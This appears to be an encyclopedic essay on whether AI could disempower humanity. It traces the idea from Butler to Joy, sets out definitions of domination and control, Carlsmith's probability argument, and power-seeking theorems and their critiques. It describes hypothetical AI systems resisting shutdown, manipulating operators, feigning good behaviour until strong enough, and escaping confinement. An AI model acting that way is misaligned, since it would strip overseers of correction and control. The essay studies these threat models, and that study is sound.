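# Human Disempowerment by AI: Whether Machines Would Keep, Enslave, Replace or Merge with Us

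## The question and where it came from

Disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that humans lose the power they now have over their own lives and the course of civilisation. People own the land and the factories, run the governments, and can unplug computers they no longer need. The question is whether AI systems could come to hold that power instead, and what would then happen to people. Writers have imagined machines that keep humans as pets, put them to work, kill them or ignore them, and some expect people to merge with the machines. People could survive and still lose their freedom from another's power, their capacity to build a decent life, or their say over where civilisation goes.

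### Judgement, side effect and competition

People who worry about AI disempowering humans often have quite different events in mind. In the version familiar from films, a powerful machine decides that people are not worth keeping because they are wasteful, dangerous or no longer useful to it. This scenario requires the machine to judge people and act on that judgement. It could also judge them worth keeping, so the outcome depends heavily on what it would value in them.

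A machine could also destroy people without having any opinion of them, as a firm might kill frogs by draining a marsh to build a warehouse. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the more plausible danger was that an AI with some unrelated aim might use scarce resources that humans need to survive. It dismissed as science fiction the "robot rebellion", in which AIs come to resent their low status. If harm to people is a side effect of how an AI uses resources, persuading it that humans are admirable would not prevent the harm unless human welfare became one of the AI's aims.

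Machines could displace humans through competition without anyone deciding that they should. Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) quotes a version of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew an analogy with what happened after a land bridge at Panama joined North and South America. Northern placental mammals, with slightly more effective metabolisms and reproductive and nervous systems, displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected superior robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond human reach, and people who could not afford the necessities of life would die out. He added that governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing robot labour to support people in comfort. Marsupials had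 no such protection, so the analogy holds only if governments become unable or unwilling to redistribute what robots produce.

The routes can overlap, but they call for different remedies. Giving each machine better goals would help against a hostile judgement or a careless side effect. It might do little against competition, because humans as a group could lose power even if every machine served its owner faithfully.

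### From Butler to Joy

Competition is the oldest of these ideas. On 13 June 1863 the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius", which *Canterbury Pieces* reprints as "Darwin Among the Machines". The writer was Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist. Darwin had published his theory less than four years before, and Butler applied it to machines, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. He asked what creature would succeed man as the dominant one on earth, and answered that people were building it by giving machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves. He expected humans to become to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans.

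Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, much as people need their livestock. He recognized that this reason would hold only until machines could reproduce on their own, which he thought very remote, though he noticed that machinery already helped to make machinery. Butler ends the letter by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

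It is hard to tell how earnestly Butler meant this, since the same letter imagines steam engines courting. Two years later, in another piece for the *Press*, he argued the opposite. He wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as separate beings and to anticipate their triumph, because they were extra limbs through which the human body was developing. The idea of merging with machines is thus nearly as old as the fear of them. Butler returned to the fear in his novel *Erewhon*, in which a writer complains that many people would accept being "gradually superseded by our own creatures" so long as they expected to live comfortably.

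The mathematician Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* when he took up the subject in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He thought that once machine thinking had begun, it would soon outstrip human powers, because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, he concluded, people should expect the machines to take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing considered switching off the power at strategic moments. Even if that kept the machines subservient, he said, humans should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He inferred control from greater intelligence without explaining why a cleverer machine would seek control or how it would get it.

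I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that machine intelligence could grow very quickly. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes the 1965 passage that made him famous. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good called the explosion unquestionable, which is too strong. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and progress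 would then slow unless the machines' design ability grew faster than the difficulty of the problems.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Good as saying in 1959 that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 Good had an answer to the proposal to cut the machine's power. He said the machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He argued that people needed to watch the machine's motivation, as with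 politicians.

The best-known remark about pets dates from the same year. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT. Minsky said that if computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The exact wording should be treated with some caution, because it comes from a journalist's report of a conversation and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". The joke was part of a discussion about the danger that a computer in charge of the economy or of nuclear defences would rank its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Darrach thought this could happen without malice, since a machine able to write its own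 programs could write one that overrode its ethical instructions. Minsky also doubted that anyone could simply pull the plug, because switching off a system that runs a whole economy would be like cutting off the country's food.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a similar comparison in an interview with *Omni*, saying he could picture a time when humans would be to robots as dogs are to humans. He was comparing abilities rather than predicting conquest; Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* reports that he doubted machines "would take over".

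Moravec had no such doubt, and he welcomed the prospect. His book *Mind Children* (1988) foresees a world in which humanity's artificial offspring have taken its place. Moravec argued that human culture already exists partly outside human genes, in libraries and computers, but still depends on people to maintain it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. Butler had thought this condition remote, and once it is met, his reason for expecting kindness no longer holds. In *The Universal Robot* Moravec added that robot slaves would slowly develop purposes of their own as they made more decisions for themselves, while also becoming indispensable.

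The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought these ideas together at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. He wrote that physical extinction was one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening, and asked readers to think of the different ways humans treat animals.

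Vinge's main addition was an argument that nobody could stop the process. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He argued that confinement would fail too, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its captors would, over years of its own time, hit on some "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Building in strict rules would make a machine less able than those without them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous, unrestricted machines. The argument for inevitability depends mostly on Vinge's assumption that rival governments or companies could not hold one another to a limit.

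Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist, brought the worry to a wide readership in *Wired* magazine. He had been disturbed by a passage he read in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy condemned the man but found some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski supposed that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. People would not deliberately hand over power, and the machines would not seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running would become too complex for humans to make, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. If humans instead kept control of the large systems, Kaczynski thought, that control would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed anyone else's work. Joy's own unease came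 from his career-long struggle to make software reliable, and he thought engineers tended to overestimate their ability to design things.

These texts rely on analogy and reasoning, not on observations of a machine that could do what they describe. Their predictions of when such machines would arrive have a poor record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, and Minsky told Darrach that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The missed dates count against the forecasters' sense of timing but not against the mechanisms they described. AI researchers now issue similar warnings about systems they have built themselves.

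### What the modern terms mean

Most of today's prominent AI systems have a language model at their core, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, and adjusts the numbers to lower the penalty. Further training uses examples of good answers and the model's own attempts, which human raters, other models or automatic tests score. Behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and a model that behaves well in every case its developers try may behave differently in a case they did not think of.

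An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world through tools, while a simple chatbot only answers questions. An agent usually runs a language model in a loop: the model reads the task, chooses an action such as running a program or sending a message, reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. Because an agent can change files or spend money, its errors can do damage before any human has read about them.

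Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend, and a system is misaligned when this fails. A capable system could know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else that training had happened to reward. A system could also be perfectly aligned with its owner but not with humanity, and help that owner push everyone else aside, as Kaczynski's elite would.

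Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain of practical importance. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a similar idea, but it has to surpass humans in every intellectual activity. Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of thinking. Stories in which a machine overpowers humanity generally assume superintelligence or something near it, but AI agents can start competing with people much earlier, when they are cheaper than people and good enough at the job.

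As of December 2026, AI agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do best when a computer can check the result, for instance by running a program's tests, and are less dependable when success is a matter of judgement.

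## What it means for humanity to be disempowered

People kept as pets, as Minsky imagined, would live well but make no decisions. People in Moravec's free market, priced out of food by robot industries, might starve even if no one gave them orders. Both groups would have lost power, but of different kinds. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), a philosophical study, distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer in an AI takeover.

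### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Having power over someone means, roughly, being able to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. This does not always harm them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach acts for the sake of their skills, careers and wellbeing, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Power over people disempowers them when it is illegitimate, and Bales calls this domination. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to those interests.

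Power can also mean the capacity to do things, whether or not anyone else is involved. Bales focuses on the capacity to build a flourishing life. People suffer incapacitation when they lose this capacity, for instance because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social ties.

Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and AI systems play the main part in determining how society develops. The end of democracy alone would not count, because humanity would keep its influence in this sense even if a single human dictator steered civilisation and everyone else had little say. Disenfranchisement can also be partial, with humans losing only some of their influence.

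An AI system that dominated people could use its power to take their food or overrule their governments, so the three losses may well occur together. But each can also occur alone. Suppose an AI system cares only about keeping one factory running, and gains so much power over a town that nobody there can refuse to work for it. It pays good wages, so the workers can still raise families and enjoy their evenings, and it has no interest in who governs the country. The workers are dominated but have lost little else. Bales points out more generally that an AI could direct human labour by growing rich and employing people, which need not spoil their daily lives, and that an AI with narrow goals has little reason to care about the shape of civilisation.

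Machines could incapacitate people without giving them orders. Many simple systems outside human control might each take a little water or farmland, much as locusts strip a field, until the people of a region could not feed themselves. Human governments elsewhere would still be setting civilisation's course.

Bales gives an example of disenfranchisement alone, in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galaxy-wide civilisation. People flourish and govern themselves on Earth. If they also have weapons that would survive an attack and allow them to retaliate, interfering may be too risky for the AI systems, so people could escape domination. They would still have no say in nearly everything the galactic civilisation does.

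Bales leaves open whether this last case should be called disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on how bad the situation would be. He adds that if the AI systems had moral status and vastly outnumbered humans, their greater influence, once they existed, might be just, but it would not follow that people should create them.

### Power that nobody uses

The factory workers' position would not improve much if the AI never gave them an order. This follows from the central idea of the political philosopher Philip Pettit, that freedom requires the absence of domination. He holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) retells Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse is not free,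 because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. Interference is "arbitrary" when those subject to it do not control it, so even a rider who is kind and knows the way can dominate the horse.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used this idea to argue against becoming an AI's pet, even a well-treated one. As Luck lays out the argument, people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. They should therefore not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist, because it could interfere arbitrarily in human choices. Sparrow thought it would not help if the AI asked people what they wanted and listened to their answers. A government also listens to its citizens, but its power is compatible with their freedom only because they can overthrow it if it fails to convince them, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

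The coach is a poor model for such a guardian because players who stop consenting can leave the team. Humanity might consent to an AI guardian when it was switched on, but if nobody could withdraw that consent later, it would mean little to people born afterwards. Bales also takes from Allen a rival test, under which power over people is domination unless its holder exercises it for their benefit. A guardian that acts for people's good would pass this test but fail Pettit's. Whether a benevolent AI ruler would disempower people therefore depends on which account of domination is right, which no discovery about AI could settle.

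Luck tests Pettit's side of the dispute by replacing the superintelligence with God. A perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful being could interfere in human choices, and people could not control that interference, remove the being or meet it as an equal. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should hope that no such being exists. Anyone who hopes that God exists therefore has to reject one of the argument's premises. Luck suggests that living under a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad.

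The comparison is useful because Luck's God is good by definition, which removes the fear that the ruler might turn cruel and leaves only the question of whether being ruled is bad in itself. An actual AI might turn cruel, because its goodness would depend on training that might have failed in ways its makers could not see. Someone who welcomes God's rule could still refuse a machine's, but their reason would be this risk, not the loss of freedom itself.

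Bales thinks that if AI systems ran crucial military and economic systems and could ignore human interests, they would very plausibly dominate people in Pettit's sense even without using that power, unless some of them built institutions to restrain the others. He mostly sets unused power aside and treats whether AI systems would use it as the open question. A warning that AI will "dominate" humanity can therefore be a fairly modest claim about what AI systems could do or a much stronger one about what they will do.

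### A dictator, a changed mind and a chimpanzee

Suppose a cruel human dictator rules the whole world and loses power to an AI. By Bales's definition, humanity is then disenfranchised, because the last human with influence over civilisation has lost it. The dictator's subjects lose no influence, since they had none. If the AI opens the prisons and feeds everyone, they become able to live well, which the dictator had prevented, although they still live under a power they cannot control. The concept of disenfranchisement is limited because it covers the influence of the species but not how people share it. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control, and he does not assume that disempowerment is always undesirable.

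The opposite difficulty arises when people still vote and get what they vote for, but an AI has influenced what they want. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) can account for the case more easily, because it treats choosing one's goals as part of being in control. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the platform's algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

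An effect like this falls short of disempowerment, since parents, newspapers and advertisers also change what people want. Chin and colleagues see a problem when people's new goals conflict with their own higher-level goals, so that they want things they would not have endorsed beforehand. This test works as long as the higher-level goals do not change. If an AI had gradually changed those too, the only remaining standard would be what people used to value, and people sometimes have good reasons to abandon their old values. None of the definitions fully solves this problem.

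Chimpanzees already live under the power of a more capable species. Humans decide how much forest chimpanzees have and whether they live in it or in a zoo, without regard to what they want. A chimpanzee in a well-guarded reserve is under human power but can still feed itself and raise its young, while one in a small cage is incapacitated as well. Disenfranchisement fits less well, because chimpanzees never had any influence over civilisation to lose. The comparison shows how humanity might end up, but it is weak evidence about whether humanity will, because chimpanzees did not build humans and had no laws or off switches to restrain them.

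### Comfortable irrelevance or oppression

If disempowerment means that humanity can no longer determine its own future, the word can mislead, because it covers both good and terrible living conditions. In one possible future, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income and have no say in how civilisation develops, but they live well and come to no harm. Their small share would not make them poor if the economy had grown a thousandfold, since even half of one percent of it would be about five times humanity's total income today. In another, humans live in permanent poverty and oppression under AI rule.

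An argument about disempowerment can mislead readers if it shows only that humans will lose most of their influence, but seems urgent because it evokes the horror of oppression. Someone who expects AI to leave people comfortable but unimportant, and finds that acceptable, can fairly object that such an argument has not shown that anything bad is likely.

A defender can answer that "disempowerment" is meant mainly for oppression or extinction, and that comfortable irrelevance would be momentous too, even if it is ethically very different. Much of the case for alarm, including the claim that people could build an AI capable of taking over, does not depend on how the word is defined. The definition does matter to the claim that a misaligned AI would try to take over, because an AI that preferred compromise to conflict might leave people comfortable but irrelevant.

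The answer identifies the ambiguity correctly, but accepting it means conceding that AI systems could hold most of the power without treating people badly. Predicting bad treatment requires a further argument. The word "comfortable" also obscures the fact that humans with a tiny share of the world's wealth and no means of defending it would keep it only as long as the AI systems allowed. They would be rich in the way that Pettit's horse is free. For anyone who rejects Pettit's view, the remaining worry is the practical one of what would keep the arrangement stable for centuries.

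In Bales's terms, the objector expects humanity to be disenfranchised but not incapacitated, and does not much mind that. The defender fears both and needs separate reasons for expecting each.

### Extinction, delegation and permanence

Bales distinguishes disempowerment from extinction, which is sometimes treated as its most extreme form because dead people have no influence, but notes that each makes the other more likely. When people lose their influence, civilisation loses a safeguard against extinction, because people who want humanity to survive no longer make many of the decisions. Extinction would almost always end human influence. The exception would be if AI systems kept carrying out a plan that humans had made.

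*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. People could be numerous and prosperous and still meet this definition. Irreversible collapse of civilisation is another possible outcome, and the outcomes can overlap.

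The second half of their definition excludes many cases that look alarming at the time, including mere dependence on machines, temporary delegation and finite interruptions of control. People keep meaningful influence, even without supervising everything an AI does, if their institutions can in practice shape its important objectives, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements under which it works.

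Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to keep the present state of human influence apart from its prospects. The first, H(t), runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much effective influence humans have at time t. The other is a probability:

Q = 1 − P(permanent loss of influence | F)

Here F is some hazardous process, such as the steady transfer of government decisions to AI, and Q is the chance that humans keep or regain meaningful influence if F occurs. If a government hands emergency powers to an AI for one year and has a reliable way to take them back, H is low during that year but Q is high. H could be high and Q low in a society where people still make every important decision but are dismantling the institutions that would let them reverse a mistake. Neither quantity comes with a way to measure it, so the notation can be used to classify claims but not to test them.

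Chin and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion. Humanity does not control the sunrise, which would happen anyway, and a lottery winner does not control the draw. Control has four requirements, and it suffers when any of them fails: the ability to choose and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to cope with whatever the surroundings produce; and subordinates whose aims fit the larger goal.

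By this definition, people lose control all the time and often regain it, as a driver may after skidding on a wet road. One of their examples is the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and, by the company's account, did the work of 700 agents. Klarna sharply slowed its hiring. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Klarna had lost some control over the quality of its service, but this was nothing like permanent disempowerment, because the company could still notice the problem and hire people.

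The AI did not gain the control that Klarna lost, and Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If people flood a court with AI-generated fake evidence, for example, the court may become unable to do its work even though no machine has taken charge of it. In AI safety, "loss of control" usually means instead that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. Either kind of loss can happen without the other. People might keep a working off switch for every AI and still lose a reliable food supply, or they might be unable to command an AI that happened not to disturb their lives.

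The two 2026 definitions therefore differ in whose power they describe and for how long. Chin and colleagues' definition can cover one person losing control for an afternoon, and they always ask who has lost control and at what level. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent loss by humanity. If humanity were rich but would never again have a say in civilisation's direction, Sienicki and Sienicki would call it permanently disempowered. Chin and colleagues would say that humanity has lost control at the highest level, though individuals may still control their own lives.

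Each definition has a weak point. Chin and colleagues let context and whoever sets the goals determine what is "plausibly attainable". If humanity gave up on governing itself and aimed only for pleasant lives, it might reliably achieve everything it attempted and so appear to be in control. Their definition needs a way to count the goals that people stopped setting because an AI had put them out of reach.

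Sienicki and Sienicki argue that it is hard to show that disempowerment is permanent, because a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A claim of permanence has to explain why every realistic route back will stay closed. People living under AI rule might go generations without knowing whether their disempowerment was permanent. The claim is even harder to support before a takeover, because it then depends on predicting what AI systems will do with their power and how well people could resist.

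## The argument that capable AI systems would take power

Turing did not explain why a clever machine would seek control. Later writers argued that power would probably help an AI agent achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent whose goals conflict with human interests would have reason to take power from people. The argument also depends on whether anyone will build such agents, how bad their goals will be and whether they would succeed.

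### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems need not be superintelligent. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities together.

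| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
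| The problem grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. The figures are his own judgements, so the product is no more reliable than they are, but it shows how much a disagreement matters. Someone who accepts his other figures but thinks it 80% likely that aligned systems will be much harder to build would get about 10%. Lowering that 80% to 20% gives 2.6%. Certainty about the incentives would raise Carlsmith's 5% estimate only to 6.4%, because he already thought them likely.

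Carlsmith's 65% for the possibility of such systems looks low given what AI agents can already do. Raising it to 95% brings the overall probability to 7.5% if the other figures stay the same. Those figures might also change, because people would have less time to learn how to align powerful systems if they arrived sooner. In May 2022 Carlsmith noted that his own estimate had risen to more than 10%.

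In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) restates the premises without making each conditional on the ones before it. This is fine for discussing them one at a time, but multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong answer. Suppose someone thinks it 40% likely that alignment is hard and 30% likely that AI systems will seek power, and believes that they will seek it only if alignment is hard. The chance of both is 30%, but multiplying the two figures gives 12%.

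### A prediction instead of a probability

A bolder version of the argument concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It has four substantive premises:

- By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
- If they are able to build it, they will.
- If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
- If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.

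"Capable" here means that the AI would succeed if it tried, so the remaining step, from trying to succeeding, is almost true by definition. Because the premises together imply the conclusion, the conclusion is at least as likely as all of them being true. It could be more likely, because someone might deliberately build an AI to seize power.

The argument that people will build such AI resembles Vinge's, because companies want profit and states want military strength. People can sometimes hold back, as treaties and caution have kept states from using nuclear weapons in war since 1945. But nuclear weapons need large, visible facilities, add little to economic growth and frighten almost everyone, whereas AI is profitable and experts disagree about whether it is dangerous. Computing power also gets cheaper and ideas leak, which eventually lets many groups build what only one laboratory can build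 today.

The more groups build such systems, the more likely it is that at least one will give its system bad goals. If fifty groups each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one failure would be about 64%. Developers now find many faults by trial and error, but they could not repair a system that had already taken power. A misaligned system that understood its position would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to do so.

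The strong meaning of "capable" makes the argument's final step easier to defend but its first premise harder. To be sure of success, an AI would have to overcome every government and every other AI system that people still controlled. If the first very powerful system were aligned, its owners might use it to stop later ones, which would then not be capable in the required sense, however clever they were. Defenders of the argument think it unwise to count on this. A careful developer would have to build the first such system, using an alignment method that had worked on weaker systems and still worked on one too dangerous to experiment with.

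### Different goals, similar means

Both versions rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the informal case in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make fewer if someone switched it off or changed its goal, and more energy, money and computing power would let it make more. The AI would therefore have reasons to protect itself, preserve its goal and acquire resources, even if it didn't fear death or want power for its own sake. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

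Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, people cannot assume that a superintelligence would outgrow a foolish goal. Defenders of the argument often compare humanity's possible future with what happened to gorillas, which lost land because people wanted it, even though few people wanted there to be fewer gorillas.

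An agent might not pursue everything that is useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values his time more than the money. Thorstad adds that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for disempowerment depends on the much stronger claim that agents would seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

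Defenders reply that if a very capable AI could disempower humanity with little effort and little risk of failure, it would give up few paperclips by doing so. Gallow answers that nobody can say how much an AI would sacrifice by taking power without knowing what it wants. The defenders are partly right, because greater ability reduces the time, materials and risk that a plan involves, and most goals give an agent some reason to want these reductions. But an agent that dislikes harming people would still have that reason not to take power, however capable it became.

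### Keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal case with mathematics. A small game, shortened from one that Gallow uses, illustrates the central idea. On the first day an agent can take prize A, which ends the game, or wait. If it waits, it can choose B, C or D instead. Nobody knows which prizes it likes.

Four prizes can be ranked in 24 ways. The agent takes A in the six rankings that put it first and waits in the other 18, or 75%. A beats any single other prize in half of the rankings, but the agent usually waits because its favourite is more likely to be among the other three prizes than to be the one on offer. With a hundred prizes, it would wait in 99% of cases.

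If prize A stands for being switched off, the agent prefers staying on under most of the rankings. The result weakens when waiting reduces the value the agent receives. Suppose each prize's value to the agent is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If waiting subtracts 0.25 from the value of the prize the agent ends up with, it waits only about half the time.

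In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version. They modelled the world as a finite set of states between which an agent moves. Each state gives the agent a fixed reward, and a reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ (gamma) for each step, where γ is less than 1. The agent always follows the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward. Turner and colleagues defined the power of being in a state s as

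Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from s onwards, with later rewards reduced by γ. R(s) is the reward for s itself, subtracted because power concerns the future. E is the average over all the rewards the states might have, weighted by likelihood. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

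Suppose the agent can never leave a certain state, such as being switched off, and the reward there is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The formula gives that state a power of 0.5, the average reward. A state from which the agent can move to any one of three such permanent states has a power of 0.75, because the agent can pick the best of the three.

Turner and colleagues proved that, for most rewards, one state gives an agent at least as much power as another if the agent's possible futures from the first include a copy of its possible futures from the second. The copy may contain different states, as long as relabelling some states would make the futures match. "Most" is defined by taking any assignment of rewards, shuffling the rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the results favour each side. They also proved that, under similar conditions,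 the action leading to the larger set of options is at least as likely to be the best one. Since a machine that is switched off has only one future, most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

These proofs assume an agent that finds the best policy in a fully specified world, and they leave out how training gives an agent its goals. They also do not prove that AI would disempower humans. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents concerned with the distant future would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

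An earlier model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015, deals with resources directly. An agent moves resources between the regions of a universe, one of which contains humanity. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will take its resources whenever this brings a net gain elsewhere. If the agent cares about the region up to some limit, it will still take its resources once the gain exceeds that limit.

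### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to these results. One, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems concern keeping options open or moving resources, while the argument needs agents that would permanently disempower humanity. In Turner's model, power only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to help people would seek power in this sense, and one that most wanted to be shut down could seek it by shutting itself down.

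Thorstad also doubts that the threat is durable, in the sense that no easy remedy would remove it. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave once it enters. There it might, for example, count sheep. In the game above, suppose prize A becomes a choice among six ways of doing nothing. There are now nine possible outcomes, and the agent's favourite is one of the harmless six in two-thirds of the rankings. Most agents would now enter Dreamland, by the same counting that implied most would avoid shutdown.

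If that is correct, engineers can easily fix the problem. If instead a clever agent would see that the six ways of doing nothing are much the same, its choice would not depend on how many states there are, and counting them would not help predict whether it would avoid shutdown. So in either case, the counting argument fails as evidence of a lasting danger.

The models also make almost no assumptions about the people who design the agent, which Thorstad calls designer neutrality. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's universe, how much the agent cares about each region comes from outside the model. If its designers made it care most about the human region, it would move resources there from everywhere else. Thorstad thinks designers could do this easily, but that assumes developers can reliably give a powerful system the values they intend, which defenders of the argument doubt.

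Thorstad's "wise fool" problem is that the models treat an agent as clever enough to defeat humanity but describe its thinking with tools too simple even for human thought. A system trained with simple rewards may come to reason in much richer ways. His related charge of amorality is that the agents in these models neither understand nor care why disempowering people is wrong. He gives the example of someone who could help an old lady across the street or could rob, insult or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour harming her, but that is no reason to expect harm, because the person's upbringing did not shuffle their values.

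Together these objections seriously weaken the theorems as evidence about real machines. They weaken the informal case less, because it does not rely on counting. The paperclip maker avoids shutdown because it cannot make paperclips when it is off, and the same reasoning applies to any machine whose goal requires it to keep working. Defenders still have to show that real systems would have such goals and would pursue them no matter how much this harmed people.

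### What random goals can predict

Gallow grants the assumption most favourable to the argument, that nobody knows anything about the goals of a superintelligent agent. He calls the agent Sia and randomly assigns each possible future a value to her. Every future has the same chance of pleasing her, and knowing the value of one does not help predict the value of another. Sia chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In a single choice between any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. So if her only options are to disempower humanity or leave it alone, and she has no later choices to make, she is no more likely to prefer one than the other.

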